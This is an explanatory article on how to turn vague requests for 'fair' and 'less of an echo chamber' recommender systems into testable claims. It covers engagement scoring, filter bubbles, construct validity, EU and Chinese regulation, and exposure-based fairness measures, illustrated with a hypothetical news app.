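# Defining fairness and diversity goals for recommender systems: measures, selective exposure and how to judge success

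## What recommender systems do and what they are asked to be

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders items for each user, such as posts, articles, videos, songs, advertisements or jobs. Social media feeds, streaming services, online shops and news apps use recommender systems. Because these systems determine much of what people see, companies, lawmakers and critics ask for them to be "fair", or to stop showing people only what they already believe. The people making these requests rarely say what would count as meeting them.

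Suppose the owners of a news app tell its engineers to make it "fair and less of an echo chamber". Suppose also that one reader has picked left-leaning articles four times out of five.

The first engineer takes "fair" to mean fair to publishers and gives each an equal share of the places on the screen. She considers a one-sided page an echo chamber, so she fills this reader's twenty places with ten left-leaning and ten right-leaning articles. Her colleague takes "fair" to mean fair to readers, and wants the app to guess a farmer's tastes as well as a city lawyer's. He finds that the software has been giving this reader nineteen left-leaning articles out of twenty, more than the reader's habits explain, and he cuts the number to sixteen. She would show a small fishing paper to everyone, while he would show it to people who fish. Both can say they did what was asked, although she would still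 call his app an echo chamber and he would say hers serves readers badly, because the request doesn't specify which meaning of "fair" or "echo chamber" to use.

### How a recommender works

*Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) describes the steps that many modern recommenders share. Moderation removes items that break the platform's rules. When a user opens the app, the system gathers candidates, typically a few hundred to a few thousand items that might suit the user. It then ranks them by giving each a score, usually a prediction of how this user will react. Many systems finish with re-ranking, which compares the high-scoring items with one another and reorders them. Systems gather candidates first because scoring every post for every user would take far too long, as the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explains in the Knight First Amendment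 Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023).

X, formerly Twitter, is a rare working example because it has published much of its code. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) traces how the software builds the main feed. It gathers about 1,700 posts from accounts the user follows and from other accounts whose posts match its models of the user's interests. Machine-learning models score the posts, and filters remove those that are too old, already seen by the user or flagged for safety. The last step adds advertisements.

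The models predict engagement, meaning reactions that the software can record, such as clicks, likes, replies and time spent watching. The predictions are based on how similar users reacted to similar posts, with similarity determined mostly by past behaviour. They are poor for any one person. According to Narayanan's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, users on most platforms engage with fewer than one in a hundred recommended posts, and on TikTok with a little over one in twenty. The predictions are much more accurate in aggregate, enough to identify posts that will draw a large audience.

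X predicts several reactions separately and has to turn them into one number. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, give the rule, which is a weighted sum:

$$S = \sum_k w_k\,p_k$$

Here $p_k$ is the predicted probability of reaction $k$ and $w_k$ is the weight that the platform puts on that reaction. In the 2023 code a reply had a weight of 13.5, a repost 1.0 and a like 0.5. The weights that X published in August 2026 cut the reply to 5.0. Two illustrative posts show how much hangs on that one number, if the other two weights stay as they were:

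| | Chance of reply | Chance of repost | Chance of like | Score, reply weight 13.5 | Score, reply weight 5.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 1% | 2% | 10% | 0.205 | 0.120 |
| Post B | 0.2% | 4% | 25% | 0.192 | 0.175 |

The order of the two posts reverses even though the forecasts stay the same. Li and Gao distinguish predicting reactions, which is a forecasting task, from setting the weights, which is a judgement by the platform. A company can check a forecast against what users go on to do, but the news app cannot determine from data whether an angry reply should count for more than a quiet read.

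Since the models usually score each item on its own, the top of the list can be repetitive. *Recommended Selves* (2026) describes a user whose top-ranked posts all come from one creator. Re-ranking then brings in posts from other creators. An ordinary commercial feed therefore already has some diversity, typically added to keep people engaged for longer rather than to serve democracy.

The system then learns from whether and how the user reacts. Reactions are hard to interpret because people pay more attention to the top of a page, so a click on the first article may be due to the article or to its position. Learning also creates a feedback loop, which Ekstrand, Das and colleagues (2021) describe in *Fairness in Information Access Systems*. When the system recommends a popular item, more people try it, which makes the item look even more popular in the data, so the system recommends it more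 often.

Published code shows outsiders only part of how a recommender system works. Bekavac and Mayer found 13 points in X's 2025 release where the running code depends on a model, service, list or setting that the release does not contain, and the components that filter and rank posts were among the hardest to inspect. Outsiders who want to know how such a system treats a publisher or a point of view mostly have to count what it shows.

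### Who has a stake, and what they can count

Users receive the recommendations. Providers are the people or organisations whose items the system recommends, which for the news app means the publishers. The platform runs the system, usually to make money. Recommendations can also affect people who may never open the app. *De-centering the (Traditional) User* (Burke, Adomavicius and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes several groups among them. It places songwriters, who earn a royalty when listeners play someone else's recording of their song, upstream of the provider. Children whose teacher picks books from a recommended list are downstream of the user. Third parties include the government agencies that enforce the law against discrimination in hiring. For the news app, freelance reporters are upstream, and everyone who lives under the government that its readers help to elect is downstream.

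These parties want different things. In Burke and colleagues' hypothetical music service, the operator earns more by favouring popular artists, at the expense of lesser-known ones trying to build an audience. *Better Feeds* (2025), by an expert group at the Knight-Georgetown Institute (KGI), describes a similar conflict between platform and user, in which a company that sells advertising benefits from short-term clicks, likes and shares whether or not users are better off in the long run.

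Providers also compete with each other in a way that users usually don't, as Ekstrand and colleagues point out. Only one item can be first in a given ranking, but good recommendations for one reader normally take nothing away from another. (Jobs and restaurant tables are exceptions because they run out.) Fairness to publishers therefore means dividing something scarce, and any change will usually leave some publisher worse off, while fairness to readers need not involve that trade-off.

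"Being shown" can refer to impressions, reach or exposure, which measure different things a publisher gets from a recommender system. An impression is one showing of one item to one user. Reach is the number of different people to whom the system has shown an item at least once. Exposure is the attention that an item or group of items can expect from its positions in the rankings. If a news app shows one article once to each of 1,000 readers and another five times to each of 200 readers, both have 1,000 impressions, but the first has a reach of 1,000 and the second a reach of 200. If 60 readers in 100 look at the top place and 5 in 100 at the tenth, 1,000 impressions bring 600 looks in the top place and 50 in the tenth. All these numbers are illustrative. A publisher can be right to complain that the app buries its work even if it gets as many impressions as other publishers, because its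 items may be ranked lower or shown to fewer people.

Not all writers use these terms this way. *Fairness and Diversity in Recommender Systems* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) defines exposure as the number of users whose recommendation lists contain an item, which is closer to reach. Without a definition, "equal exposure" could mean either, and the two measures can rank items differently.

### Fairness and diversity

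Fairness concerns who gets shown or who gets served well, while diversity is about the range of things a person sees. The news app's owners put both goals into one sentence, as people tend to do.

A fairness request might concern providers, for example that small publishers get the same chance of a recommendation as large ones. It might also concern users, for example that the app works as well for women as for men, or as well for new users as for those with years of clicks. Ekstrand and colleagues distinguish "bias" from "fairness", which are often confused. They use "bias" to mean a systematic deviation from some target, which is a fact about the system, and "fairness" to mean a judgement of how the system treats people under some moral, legal or ethical standard. They add that fairness has no single definition, so a measurement can establish a bias without settling whether it is unfair.

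Diversity concerns what a single reader is shown. Viewpoint diversity, for example, is the range of positions on an issue that a user sees. A page of twenty articles from twenty publishers, all making the same case about a tax bill, would treat the publishers evenly but give the reader only one opinion. A page with ten articles for the bill and ten against, all from two large newspaper groups, would do well on viewpoint diversity but give small publishers no exposure.

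The same software can often serve both fairness and diversity, which is one reason people confuse them. Ekstrand and colleagues accept that more diverse results will probably often be fairer to providers too, but they hold that the two goals "flow from different normative concerns" and need separate measures. *Understanding Diversity in Session-Based Recommendation* (2022) gives the example of a pool of job applicants that is 10% women and 90% men. Under a diversity goal, the results should be half women and half men, while under statistical parity, a standard fairness rule, they should be 10% women and 90% men, like the pool. Someone who asks for "fair representation of women" could mean either.

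Diversity and fairness can also conflict. Leonhardt, Anand and Khosla (2018), in *User Fairness in Recommender Systems*, tested two algorithms that reorder lists for diversity and found that as overall diversity increased, so did the disparity among users. This two-page study does not show that the conflict is unavoidable, but it does show that a gain in diversity is not enough to establish that a system is fair.

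### The reader's choice and the system's doing

"Echo chamber" is a loose term for a setting in which people mostly hear their own views repeated, whatever the cause. Two more precise terms specify the cause. Selective exposure occurs when people choose content that matches their views, while a filter bubble forms when algorithms choose it for them.

Selective exposure is people's tendency to choose information that agrees with what they already believe. The idea goes back to the social psychologist Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, published in 1957. Festinger held that conflicting beliefs cause discomfort, and that people try to reduce this discomfort and avoid information likely to increase it. The theory predates recommender systems by decades and applies wherever people can choose between sources, such as two newspapers. Later experiments have given mixed results on how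 strong the tendency is.

A filter bubble forms when a personalising system, rather than the user's own choice, narrows what the user sees. The activist Eli Pariser coined the term around 2010 and popularised it in a 2011 book. In an interview with The Marginalian (2011), he called it "the personal universe of information that you live in online", which filters build for each person. His best-known example, which he retold in WNYC Studios' *The Filter Bubble*, concerns two people who searched for "BP" during the company's oil spill. One got information about the spill and its environmental consequences, and the other got stock tips. This example is weak evidence for filter bubbles. When the journalist Jacob Weisberg had five people with different politics run searches in June 2011, he saw only minor differences. The BP example also doesn't show whether the system or the user caused the narrowing,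 because the person who got stock tips may have spent years clicking on them.

Any recommender that learns from choices can turn a reader's mild preference into a feed that favors it more strongly, and the reader then chooses from that feed. Narayanan, in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, objects to arguments over whether YouTube's algorithm pushes people down rabbit holes or people go there by themselves. He thinks users and the algorithm produce such effects together, and that researchers are not close to being able to observe the whole feedback loop.

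The distinction still matters because it changes what the news app's owners would be doing. Removing a tilt that the software added gives readers back what they chose, but if readers chose the tilt themselves, a more balanced page overrides them. The owners may have good civic reasons for overriding readers, but they would need to give those reasons rather than describe the change as fixing the algorithm.

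### Proxies and Goodhart's law

A proxy is a quantity that software can compute and that stands in for a goal nobody can measure directly. The usual proxy is engagement, such as clicks and likes. A platform may want loyal, contented users, but that goal does not help it decide which post to show one person at one moment, whereas it can use clicks and likes to assess every post. *Bridging Systems* (2023) says that engagement is often an effective proxy for what people want, but that relying on it can also reward people for making content that is misleading, outrageous or addictive.

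Diversity measures are also proxies, sometimes several steps removed from the goal. Stray and colleagues give the example of a news recommender whose designers want readers to understand more than one political perspective, and decide to show them more varied articles. To measure variety, the designers ask human raters whether a set of articles includes constructive contributions from several perspectives, then train a model to predict the raters' answers. The recommender then tries to increase the model's prediction. This approach assumes that readers currently see too little variety and that more of it would make them more tolerant. Stray and colleagues call the evidence on both assumptions mixed.

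Proxies tend to get worse with use. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Stray and colleagues give the example of school tests. When scores decide which pupils move up, teachers start teaching to the test, and the scores no longer mean what they did. Something similar happened at YouTube, which until 2012 ranked videos by how likely people were to click on them. Clicks had been a reasonable sign of interest, but video makers learned to attract them with lurid preview pictures, and YouTube changed its target to watch time.

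The news app could likewise meet its target without showing the reader any more disagreement than before. Suppose its owners measure the share of articles on the left-leaning reader's page that come from right-leaning publishers, and set the target at half. Football reports and recipes from right-leaning papers, placed at the bottom of the page, would meet it. A ranker that learns from clicks would produce this result without anyone planning it if the reader skips the political columns and opens the recipes.

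## Turning a vague request into a claim that can be tested

The page of football reports and recipes meets the owners' target because nobody said what the target was for. Engineers can test a claim about a recommender only if they know who is thought to be harmed, how, and compared with what. "Fair and less of an echo chamber" leaves out all three, as do most similar requests, including some legal requirements.

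### Why people disagree about "fair"

Jacobs and Wallach (2019) call fairness an essentially contested construct in *Measurement and Fairness*. A construct is an idea, such as intelligence or social class, that people can't observe directly and have to infer from things they can observe. An essentially contested construct has several meanings, which depend on context and sometimes conflict.

Jacobs and Wallach's main example is COMPAS, software that scores how likely a defendant in the US justice system is to reoffend. Journalists showed that it wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk more often than white ones, and wrongly rated white defendants as low risk more often than Black ones. Its maker, Northpointe, answered that Black and white defendants with a high-risk score were equally likely to reoffend. Researchers then proved that a system like COMPAS can't meet both standards when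 the two groups reoffend at different rates. Jacobs and Wallach argue that this apparently mathematical dispute was really about values. More data would not have settled it, because one side wanted errors to fall evenly on both groups and the other wanted a score to mean the same thing for everyone.

Two engineers at a news app could agree on every number in the logs and still disagree about whether the app is fair.

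### What providers ask for

Asking providers, the people whose content or profiles a system recommends, doesn't produce a single definition of fairness either. In *Recommend Me?*, Smith, Satwani and colleagues (2024) ran four online focus groups with 13 providers. Six made content for platforms such as Instagram and YouTube, and seven used dating apps. The researchers deliberately gave no definition of fairness. They asked participants what had felt unfair, then had them write their own goals, definitions and measures.

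The creators mostly complained of too little exposure. One gained a follower or two a day while accounts doing the same kind of work had tens of thousands. The dating-app users mostly complained that the apps showed them to the wrong people. Two who did not want to meet men kept getting likes from men, and a third received a racist message from someone outside his stated preferences. For these participants, wider exposure could bring harassment. The dating-app users raised this worry, but it also applies outside dating. Smith and colleagues cite earlier research on trans creators who wanted TikTok to stop showing their videos to transphobic viewers, because that could lead to hate speech. Similarly, a news app that showed a local columnist's piece on immigration to thousands of hostile readers would increase her reach, but she might well not want that exposure.

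Some participants wanted incompatible things, so no platform policy could satisfy all of them. An illustrator thought Instagram should ban AI-generated art, which she saw as theft from artists. Another participant made AI-generated art and thought that suppressing it would be unfair to him.

The participants also found it hard to say how much fairness would be enough. One creator proposed that average exposure for different demographic groups should be within 5% of each other. A dating-app user wanted a profile to reach at least 50% to 60% of the people it was meant for. Another participant asked why such "arbitrary numbers" should mark success or failure. The best objection, from one participant, was that a platform could meet a target for a small group by making itself so unpleasant that the group left. The news app could do this accidentally, because if the publishers it treats worst withdraw,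 the average for those that remain goes up.

A sample of thirteen people, most of them white women, is not enough to tell how common any of these views are, but it does show that "more exposure" is not a safe definition of fairness to providers.

### What gets in the way inside companies

For *Fairness-in-the-Workflow*, Yan, Harvey and colleagues (2025) interviewed 11 engineers and researchers who build recommenders at seven large technology companies, each serving more than a billion customers a year. The interviews lasted 45 minutes to an hour and took place over three weeks in 2022.

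The practitioners distinguished fairness that the law requires from other fairness goals, which were harder to meet. Even for legal requirements, such as avoiding racial discrimination in US job recommendations, they had no standard tools. Racial discrimination is illegal in a system that recommends jobs but not in one that recommends dates, so a team can't assume that one product's rule applies to another. Some teams also tried to stop popular items from crowding out the rest, although no law protects a creator for being unpopular. One practitioner said that with thousands of groups, it was nearly impossible to treat them all alike.

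So the teams invented their own measures, starting from intuition, and typically ended a project with more than five new ones. Half of the practitioners had trouble reusing measures that colleagues had built earlier, because nobody had written down what the measures were for. All 11 spent a tenth of their time or less on fairness. Every company had a team of fairness specialists, but they usually got involved after the system had gone live and sometimes commented on a design that had since changed.

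The practitioners' dealings with company lawyers went much better than those with the fairness teams. The lawyers joined early and gave definite instructions about which data the system could use. "If they said 'no,' then it is a clear 'no'," one practitioner told the researchers, and another wished for fairness guidelines as clear as the legal ones. The comparison is a little harsh on the fairness teams, because it is easier to give definite instructions about data use than to say exactly what a fair ranking would look like.

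People who agree to talk about fairness probably care about it more than their coworkers do, and Yan and colleagues interviewed nobody from the legal or fairness teams. The researchers claim only that these obstacles exist, not that they are typical.

### What lawmakers have asked for

Lawmakers have not supplied the missing definition. Article 34 of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires very large platforms, those with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, to "diligently identify, analyse and assess any systemic risks" from their services at least once a year. These risks include "any actual or foreseeable negative effects for the exercise of fundamental rights", among them media pluralism and non-discrimination. Another clause, which Lisbon Public Law quotes, covers effects on "civic discourse and electoral processes, and public security". A small publisher's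 complaint could come under media pluralism, and a complaint about echo chambers under civic discourse.

The Act specifies who must assess the risks and how often, and requires them to consider each risk's severity and probability. It does not specify what counts as a negative effect on civic discourse, whose discourse matters, or what baseline to compare it with. *The Politics of Risk in the Digital Services Act* describes the list of risks as broad and ambiguous enough to cover a huge range of policy questions.

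Platforms have filled the gaps in different ways. Watolla (2026), in *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures*, compared the first two rounds of reports from social media companies and found that very few define "systemic risk", and those that do mostly repeat the Act's wording. To rate severity, Snapchat used three levels, Pinterest four, and Meta, TikTok, X and LinkedIn five, while Google used no scale. The criteria also differed. X considered how far a harm can be put right, whereas Meta considered which demographic group it affects. A "medium" risk on one platform therefore can't be compared with a "medium" on another. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Systemic Risk Assessment under the Digital Services Act* (2025) calls for consistent and reliable metrics.

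Enforcement has begun to make the duty more specific. On 6 November 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had failed both to assess and to limit the "rabbit hole effect" of its recommender (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*). Officials called this the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommender (Martin, 2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'*). The findings are not final, and TikTok can contest them.

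The Commission's complaint is much closer to a testable claim than Article 34 is. It specifies a harm (damage to mental health), the people most at risk (minors and vulnerable adults) and something to count (repeated videos about sadness, isolation or body image). But it doesn't specify how many such videos in a row are too many. It also concerns mental health rather than politics, so it gives the news app a method but no standard for a balanced page.

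Chinese regulators have come closer to naming echo chambers as the problem. China's rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, encourage platforms to remove duplicates and break up runs of similar items. In November 2024 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, and three other government bodies opened a campaign against "information cocoons", roughly the Chinese term for filter bubbles. They told platforms to make recommendations more varied and not to hook users by pushing highly similar content, but they did not define "highly similar". Ten clips about ten football clubs would count as similar if the platform sorted them by topic, but not if it sorted them by club. Varied topics also don't guarantee varied opinions, since a feed could show items on tax, schools and immigration that all take the same side.

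### From one sentence to four claims

Someone who receives such a request has to settle five things before anyone can test it.

The first thing to specify is the harm, because the rest depends on it. If small publishers suffer because too few people have heard of them, the app should measure reach. If they suffer because their articles sit at the bottom of the page, where few people look, it should measure exposure.

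The next step is to define the people affected. The definition has to include those who left during the period, because otherwise driving users away could improve the app's score. It should also be narrow enough to measure. The news app doesn't have data on everyone who lives in a democracy, even though that may be the morally right group to include.

The unit counted could be an impression, a person reached, an article or a survey answer. The app compares the count with a baseline, such as the catalogue, the population or the reader's own history, and needs a limit on how far the count can be from that baseline. Reasonable baselines can lead to opposite conclusions about the same numbers. The claim also needs a time span, because a page can look one-sided on the day a party holds its conference and balanced over the month.

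The owners' sentence might then become the four claims below. All the limits are illustrative, and other owners could defend different ones.

| Claim | Harm | People affected | Unit counted | Baseline and limit | Time span |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Small publishers | The app buries their work | Publishers with fewer than ten journalists, including any that left | Exposure | At least 80% of their share of new articles | One month |
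| 2. Country readers | The app serves them worse | Readers living outside cities | Readers who say in a survey that the page was worth opening | At most 5 percentage points below city readers | Three months |
| 3. Added tilt | The app narrows a page beyond the reader's own choices | Readers who often open political articles | Impressions of articles from publishers on the reader's side | At most 5 percentage points above their share of the reader's own picks | One month |
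| 4. Missing arguments | The reader never meets the case against their own side | The same readers | Articles shown that argue a position on a political issue | At least one in five argues against the reader's side | One week |

The first two claims are about fairness and the other two are about the echo chamber. Claim 3 is about what the software adds, while claim 4 applies even if the reader chose the narrowness. One weakness of claim 3 is that the reader made those picks from a page the app had already ranked. The engineers could get a cleaner baseline from what the reader opens on a page with no personalised ranking.

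Suppose the app now reserves some places for small publishers, and the engineers check all four claims three months later. The numbers are again illustrative. Small publishers supply 30% of new articles and get 27% of the exposure. The minimum is 80% of 30%, or 24%, so claim 1 holds. Seventy percent of city readers say the page was worth opening, compared with 62% of country readers, so claim 2 fails. The gap may have arisen because most of the small publishers in the catalogue cover city neighbourhoods. The reader who picks left-leaning articles 80% of the time now gets 17 of 20 articles, or 85%, from left-leaning publishers, so claim 3 just holds for this reader. But claim 4 fails, because the other three articles are match reports and every opinion piece on the page argues for the left.

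The owners could truthfully announce that small publishers are getting a fair share even if a farmer is right that the app serves him worse than it serves a lawyer in town.

Small changes of wording can also change whether a claim passes. If the owners had asked for 95% of the small publishers' share of articles instead of 80%, the limit would have been 28.5% and claim 1 would have failed on the same data. The first engineer's page of ten left-leaning and ten right-leaning articles passes claim 3 because the claim rules out only a tilt towards the reader's own side. If the owners had written "at most 5 percentage points away in either direction", her page would have failed by a wide margin. Someone has to choose between these versions, because the choice can't be derived from the data.

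### Checking that the measure fits the idea

A claim can be precise and still use a measure of the wrong thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures the idea it is meant to measure. Jacobs and Wallach list seven aspects of it and add a separate check on reliability. They stress that validity is a matter of degree.

The measure the owners first thought of, the share of a page that comes from publishers on the other side, could be used to measure how much disagreement a reader meets.

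Reliability means that the measure gives similar results when nothing relevant has changed. Jacobs and Wallach cite an experienced New York teacher whom a statistical model scored at 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next, though his teaching almost certainly hadn't changed that much. If the reader's score jumps from 10% to 60% between two ordinary weeks, the engineers should find out why before they use the measure.

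The easiest test is whether the results look plausible, which researchers call face validity. The publisher share does well on this test because a page with only left-leaning publishers scores zero for this reader and a mixed page scores higher. A measure that fails this test is unlikely to do well on the others, but passing it is only weak evidence that the measure is valid.

Content validity is the extent to which a measure covers the whole idea and nothing else. The publisher share has poor content validity because it counts the football reports and recipes as disagreement and misses a conservative column in a left-leaning paper. Such mistakes can do serious damage. Jacobs and Wallach describe US healthcare software that chose patients for extra help by predicting the cost of their care, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more. Black patients had less access to care, so less had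 been spent on them than on white patients with the same needs. In one such system, only 18% of the patients selected were Black.

The engineers can also test the measure's convergent validity by comparing it with another measure they already trust. They might pay people to read 200 pages from the app and list the positions on each. If pages with a high publisher share contain no more positions than pages with a low one, that is evidence against the measure. The second measure must not have the same flaw as the first, though. Jacobs and Wallach note that two crime-risk scores would probably agree if both used arrests as a stand-in for crimes committed, and both would miss crimes that led to no arrest. Checking the publisher share against a rival app's publisher labels would have the same problem, because both use publishers as a stand-in for positions.

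Discriminant validity is about whether the measure also picks up things it isn't meant to. If right-leaning papers in the catalogue print more sport, the reader's score will rise whenever there is a big match.

A good measure should also predict outcomes that were not used to calculate it. If the harm is that readers never meet the other side's case, readers with high scores should be better at stating that case in a short quiz. This is probably the most useful test for the news app and the hardest to interpret. A poor result could mean that the measure is bad, or that it is fine but people don't learn much from articles they disagree with. The engineers would need the paid readers' lists to tell which. Jacobs and Wallach treat support for wider theories about the concept being measured as a separate aspect of validity, called hypothesis validity, but admit that the line between this and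 predictive validity is not always clear.

In their last test, the engineers check what happens once people act on the measure. If the app rewards publishers for counting as right-leaning, some will seek the label without changing what they print. The engineers can't learn this from old data, so they have to repeat the check after launch.

These tests work for rankings as well as for courts and hospitals. *Gender Stereotype Reinforcement* (2020) applied them to a measure of how much search rankings convey gender stereotypes, and tested the measure's reliability by experiment.

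TikTok's risk report under the Digital Services Act relies partly on a measure that doesn't show whether its main safeguard works. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, explains that this safeguard is a set of "dispersion models", meant to stop the feed from serving a series of similar videos on themes that break no rule but may do harm through repetition. TikTok rated the remaining risk as medium, partly because of how many videos it had removed for breaking its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. But dispersion deals with videos that TikTok leaves up, so removals could double without changing how many gloomy videos in a row a teenager gets. TikTok also doesn't disclose how much repetition it tolerates, and it judges the tools it offers users by how many people adopt them, not by what the tools achieve. Isola would test whether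 the safeguards reduce how often, and for how long, people get such sequences, which TikTok could measure from its logs.

### How far a rough definition goes

All this takes time, and one can object that people can recognize the worst harms without it. If small publishers supplied 30% of the news app's articles and got 1% of the exposure, hardly anyone would wait for an agreed theory of fairness before calling that a problem. *Researching Systemic Risks under the Digital Services Act* (Marsh, 2024) offers some support. After a series of activities with outside researchers, Marsh found that many of their difficulties were practical rather than conceptual, and that they were able and willing to point to possible cases of systemic risk even though the term was vague. The Commission also reached its preliminary finding against TikTok without a number for how much repetition is too much.

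Jacobs and Wallach also think people can measure a contested idea without a complete definition, as long as they state which meaning they are measuring.

The objection is right that a rough definition is good enough for detecting a problem, but it doesn't help much with fixing one. Once the small publishers' share has risen from 1% to 20%, the people who agreed that 1% was a scandal will start to disagree about whether 20% is enough, and the engineers can't use a rough definition to decide whether to stop. If the finding against TikTok stands, the company will likewise need to know how many similar videos in a row the Commission would accept. A rough measure is also easy to mistake for a finished one. A dating-app user in the focus groups that Smith and colleagues ran feared that developers would keep one number at an acceptable level and stop looking into complaints that the number doesn't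 capture. A company that wants to announce that its app is now fair needs a full definition.

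## Measuring fair representation and exposure

Claim 1 is about how much exposure small publishers get, and claim 2 is about how well the app serves country readers. To check either claim, the engineers need a formula, and researchers have published dozens. In *A Unifying and General Account of Fairness Measurement in Recommender Systems*, Amigó, Deldjoo and colleagues sort these formulas by five choices: what the system hands out (exposure, or recommendations that suit the user); who gets it (users or providers); whether to compare two groups, many groups or individuals; how the screen presents the items; and what division would count as fair. They found that researchers often use different formulas for the same purpose, or a formula that doesn't suit their case.

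### Groups and individuals

Measures of fairness to providers mostly compare exposure, while measures of fairness to users mostly compare how good the recommendations are. Either kind can compare groups or individuals, and the two comparisons can disagree. Suppose the app carries ten small publishers, which together get 27% of the exposure, as in the check of claim 1. If one of them gets 18 percentage points of that and the other nine get one point each, claim 1 still holds, though nine publishers have good reason to complain. (These numbers are illustrative.)

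*Equity of Attention* (Biega, Gummadi and Weikum, 2018) defines fairness as every individual getting attention in proportion to relevance, and points out that every group then does too. Group measures are still worth keeping, partly because discrimination law is mostly about groups. The figure for a single reader or article also rests on only a handful of clicks, so a small disadvantage that affects a whole group is much easier to see in an average over thousands of readers or articles.

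### Slots and attention

Take an illustrative page of ten articles, on which large publishers (group A) hold the first five ranks and small publishers (group B) hold ranks 6 to 10. The simplest measure is the share of slots:

$$\text{Share of slots}(G)=\frac{\text{slots filled by items from }G}{\text{all slots}}$$

Group B has five of the ten slots, or 50%. This measure suits a screen that shows a few items side by side. On a page that readers scroll through, it counts the tenth article as much as the first.

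To count attention, the engineers give each rank $j$ a weight $v_j$, which stands for the fraction of users who look at that rank. Singh and Joachims (2018), in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, define the exposure of item $i$ as

$$\text{Exposure}(i)=\sum_{j}P_{ij}\,v_j$$

where $P_{ij}$ is the probability that the system puts item $i$ at rank $j$. The probability is there because a system can vary the order from one user to the next. If the order is fixed, an item's exposure is just the weight of its rank.

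The usual weight for rank $j$ is $1/\log_2(j+1)$, which is 1 for the top rank, 0.63 for the second, 0.36 for the sixth and 0.29 for the tenth. The ten weights add up to 4.544 and those for ranks 6 to 10 to 1.595, so group B gets 35% of the exposure with 50% of the slots. Alternating the two groups down the page, with a large publisher first, would raise group B's share to 44.5%. If the groups keep alternating, the app can reach 50% only by putting a small publisher first for some readers.

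The logarithmic weight is a convention from the evaluation of search engines, and nobody has measured it on this app. Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation Measures of Individual Item Fairness for Recommender Systems*, list the alternatives in use. Some measures give every rank the same weight. Others give each rank a fixed fraction of the weight of the rank above, and published studies have set that fraction at 0.8 and at 0.5. The choice makes a big difference to group B:

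| Weight of each rank | Group B's share of exposure |
|---|---|
| The same for all ranks | 50% |
| $1/\log_2(\text{rank}+1)$ | 35% |
| 80% of the rank above | 25% |
| Half of the rank above | 3% |

If 60 readers in 100 look at the top place and 5 in 100 look at the tenth, the top place gets twelve times as much exposure. With the logarithmic weight, the ratio is only three and a half, which would make the app look fairer than it is. The engineers should therefore estimate their own weights, for example by swapping articles between ranks for a few readers and seeing how the clicks change.

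Even a good estimate of attention goes out of date. Patro, Porcaro and colleagues (2022), in *Fair ranking*, note that attention depends on the layout, the size of the pictures and the wording of the summaries, which platforms keep changing. A conspicuous item can also draw more attention than its rank would predict, according to research cited in *Fairness of Exposure in Light of Incomplete Exposure Estimation* (2022). A small publisher with a striking photograph at rank 8 may get more attention than the formula predicts, and its plainer neighbours may get less.

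Exposure is also only a proxy for what publishers want, such as subscribers or income. Patro and colleagues give timing as one reason exposure may not bring these benefits. Breaking news loses its value within hours, so a publisher that gets its fair share of exposure a day late gains little. Discrimination by users is another reason. If employers pass over applicants of one race after seeing them, equal exposure won't get those applicants equal job offers.

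### Compared with what

Whether 35% is fair to group B depends on the baseline. Suppose that small publishers supply 30% of the articles in the catalogue, and that the articles on the page by small publishers account for 40% of the page's total relevance, meaning how well they suit the reader. (Both numbers are illustrative.)

| Baseline | Target for group B | Exposure as a percentage of the target |
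|---|---|---|
| Equal shares for both groups | 50% | 70% |
| Share of relevance | 40% | 88% |
| Share of the catalogue | 30% | 117% |

Group B falls well short of the first target, falls slightly short of the second and exceeds the third. If the owners apply their 80% minimum to each target, the app fails on the first and passes on the other two. Small and large publishers could therefore both cite these results to support their case.

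The terminology is also confusing because researchers use similar names for different rules. Amigó and colleagues use "parity" for equal shares between groups, whatever their size. Singh and Joachims use "demographic parity" for equal average exposure per item, which gives a bigger group a bigger share. The two rules give the same result on the ten-article page because each group has five articles. But if small publishers supply 30% of the articles in a catalogue, parity would give them 50% of the exposure, while demographic parity would give them 30%.

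Equal shares make sense when the groups have an equal claim to be heard regardless of how much they produce, as the two sides in a referendum do. Biega and colleagues recommend equal attention for individuals in a similar case, when an information site lists election candidates, and also when the people running a system suspect that its relevance scores are biased. One objection to equal shares is that the target depends on how the groups are drawn. If the owners divided small publishers into rural and urban groups, equal shares for three groups would entitle small publishers to two-thirds of the exposure. Another objection is that equal shares take no account of what readers want.

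Claim 1 uses the catalogue as its baseline because it is the easiest to count and doesn't require anyone to judge an article's quality. But the catalogue may already exclude some publishers, for example if the app's terms keep out those that can't afford a lawyer. Publishers can also enlarge their share of it by splitting one story into five. Patro and colleagues describe near-duplicate listings as a known way to exploit ranking systems that guarantee something to every item.

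A population baseline avoids that second problem because it doesn't come from the search engine's catalogue of pictures, but it requires choosing a population. Singh and Joachims use the example of an image search for "CEO". A user might expect the results to reflect the real proportion of women among chief executives, while someone who wants to change that proportion could reasonably prefer that women make up half the results.

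### Exposure in proportion to relevance

One argument for measuring exposure against relevance is that sorting by relevance can turn a small difference in relevance into a large difference in exposure. Singh and Joachims give an example in which three men and three women apply for a software job. The share of employers who would find each applicant relevant is 80%, 79% and 78% for the men and 77%, 76% and 75% for the women. Sorting by relevance puts all three men on top, although the groups' average relevance differs by only three percentage points. Singh and Joachims report that the women get 30% less exposure than the men, but the logarithmic weight they use gives 45%.

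Demographic parity would close that gap at little cost to employers, since the six applicants are almost equally good. But it would require the same ranking if hardly any employers found the women relevant, and then roughly every second applicant on the list would be unsuitable. Singh and Joachims therefore also define a rule under which exposure follows relevance:

$$\frac{\text{Exposure}(A)}{\text{Relevance}(A)}=\frac{\text{Exposure}(B)}{\text{Relevance}(B)}$$

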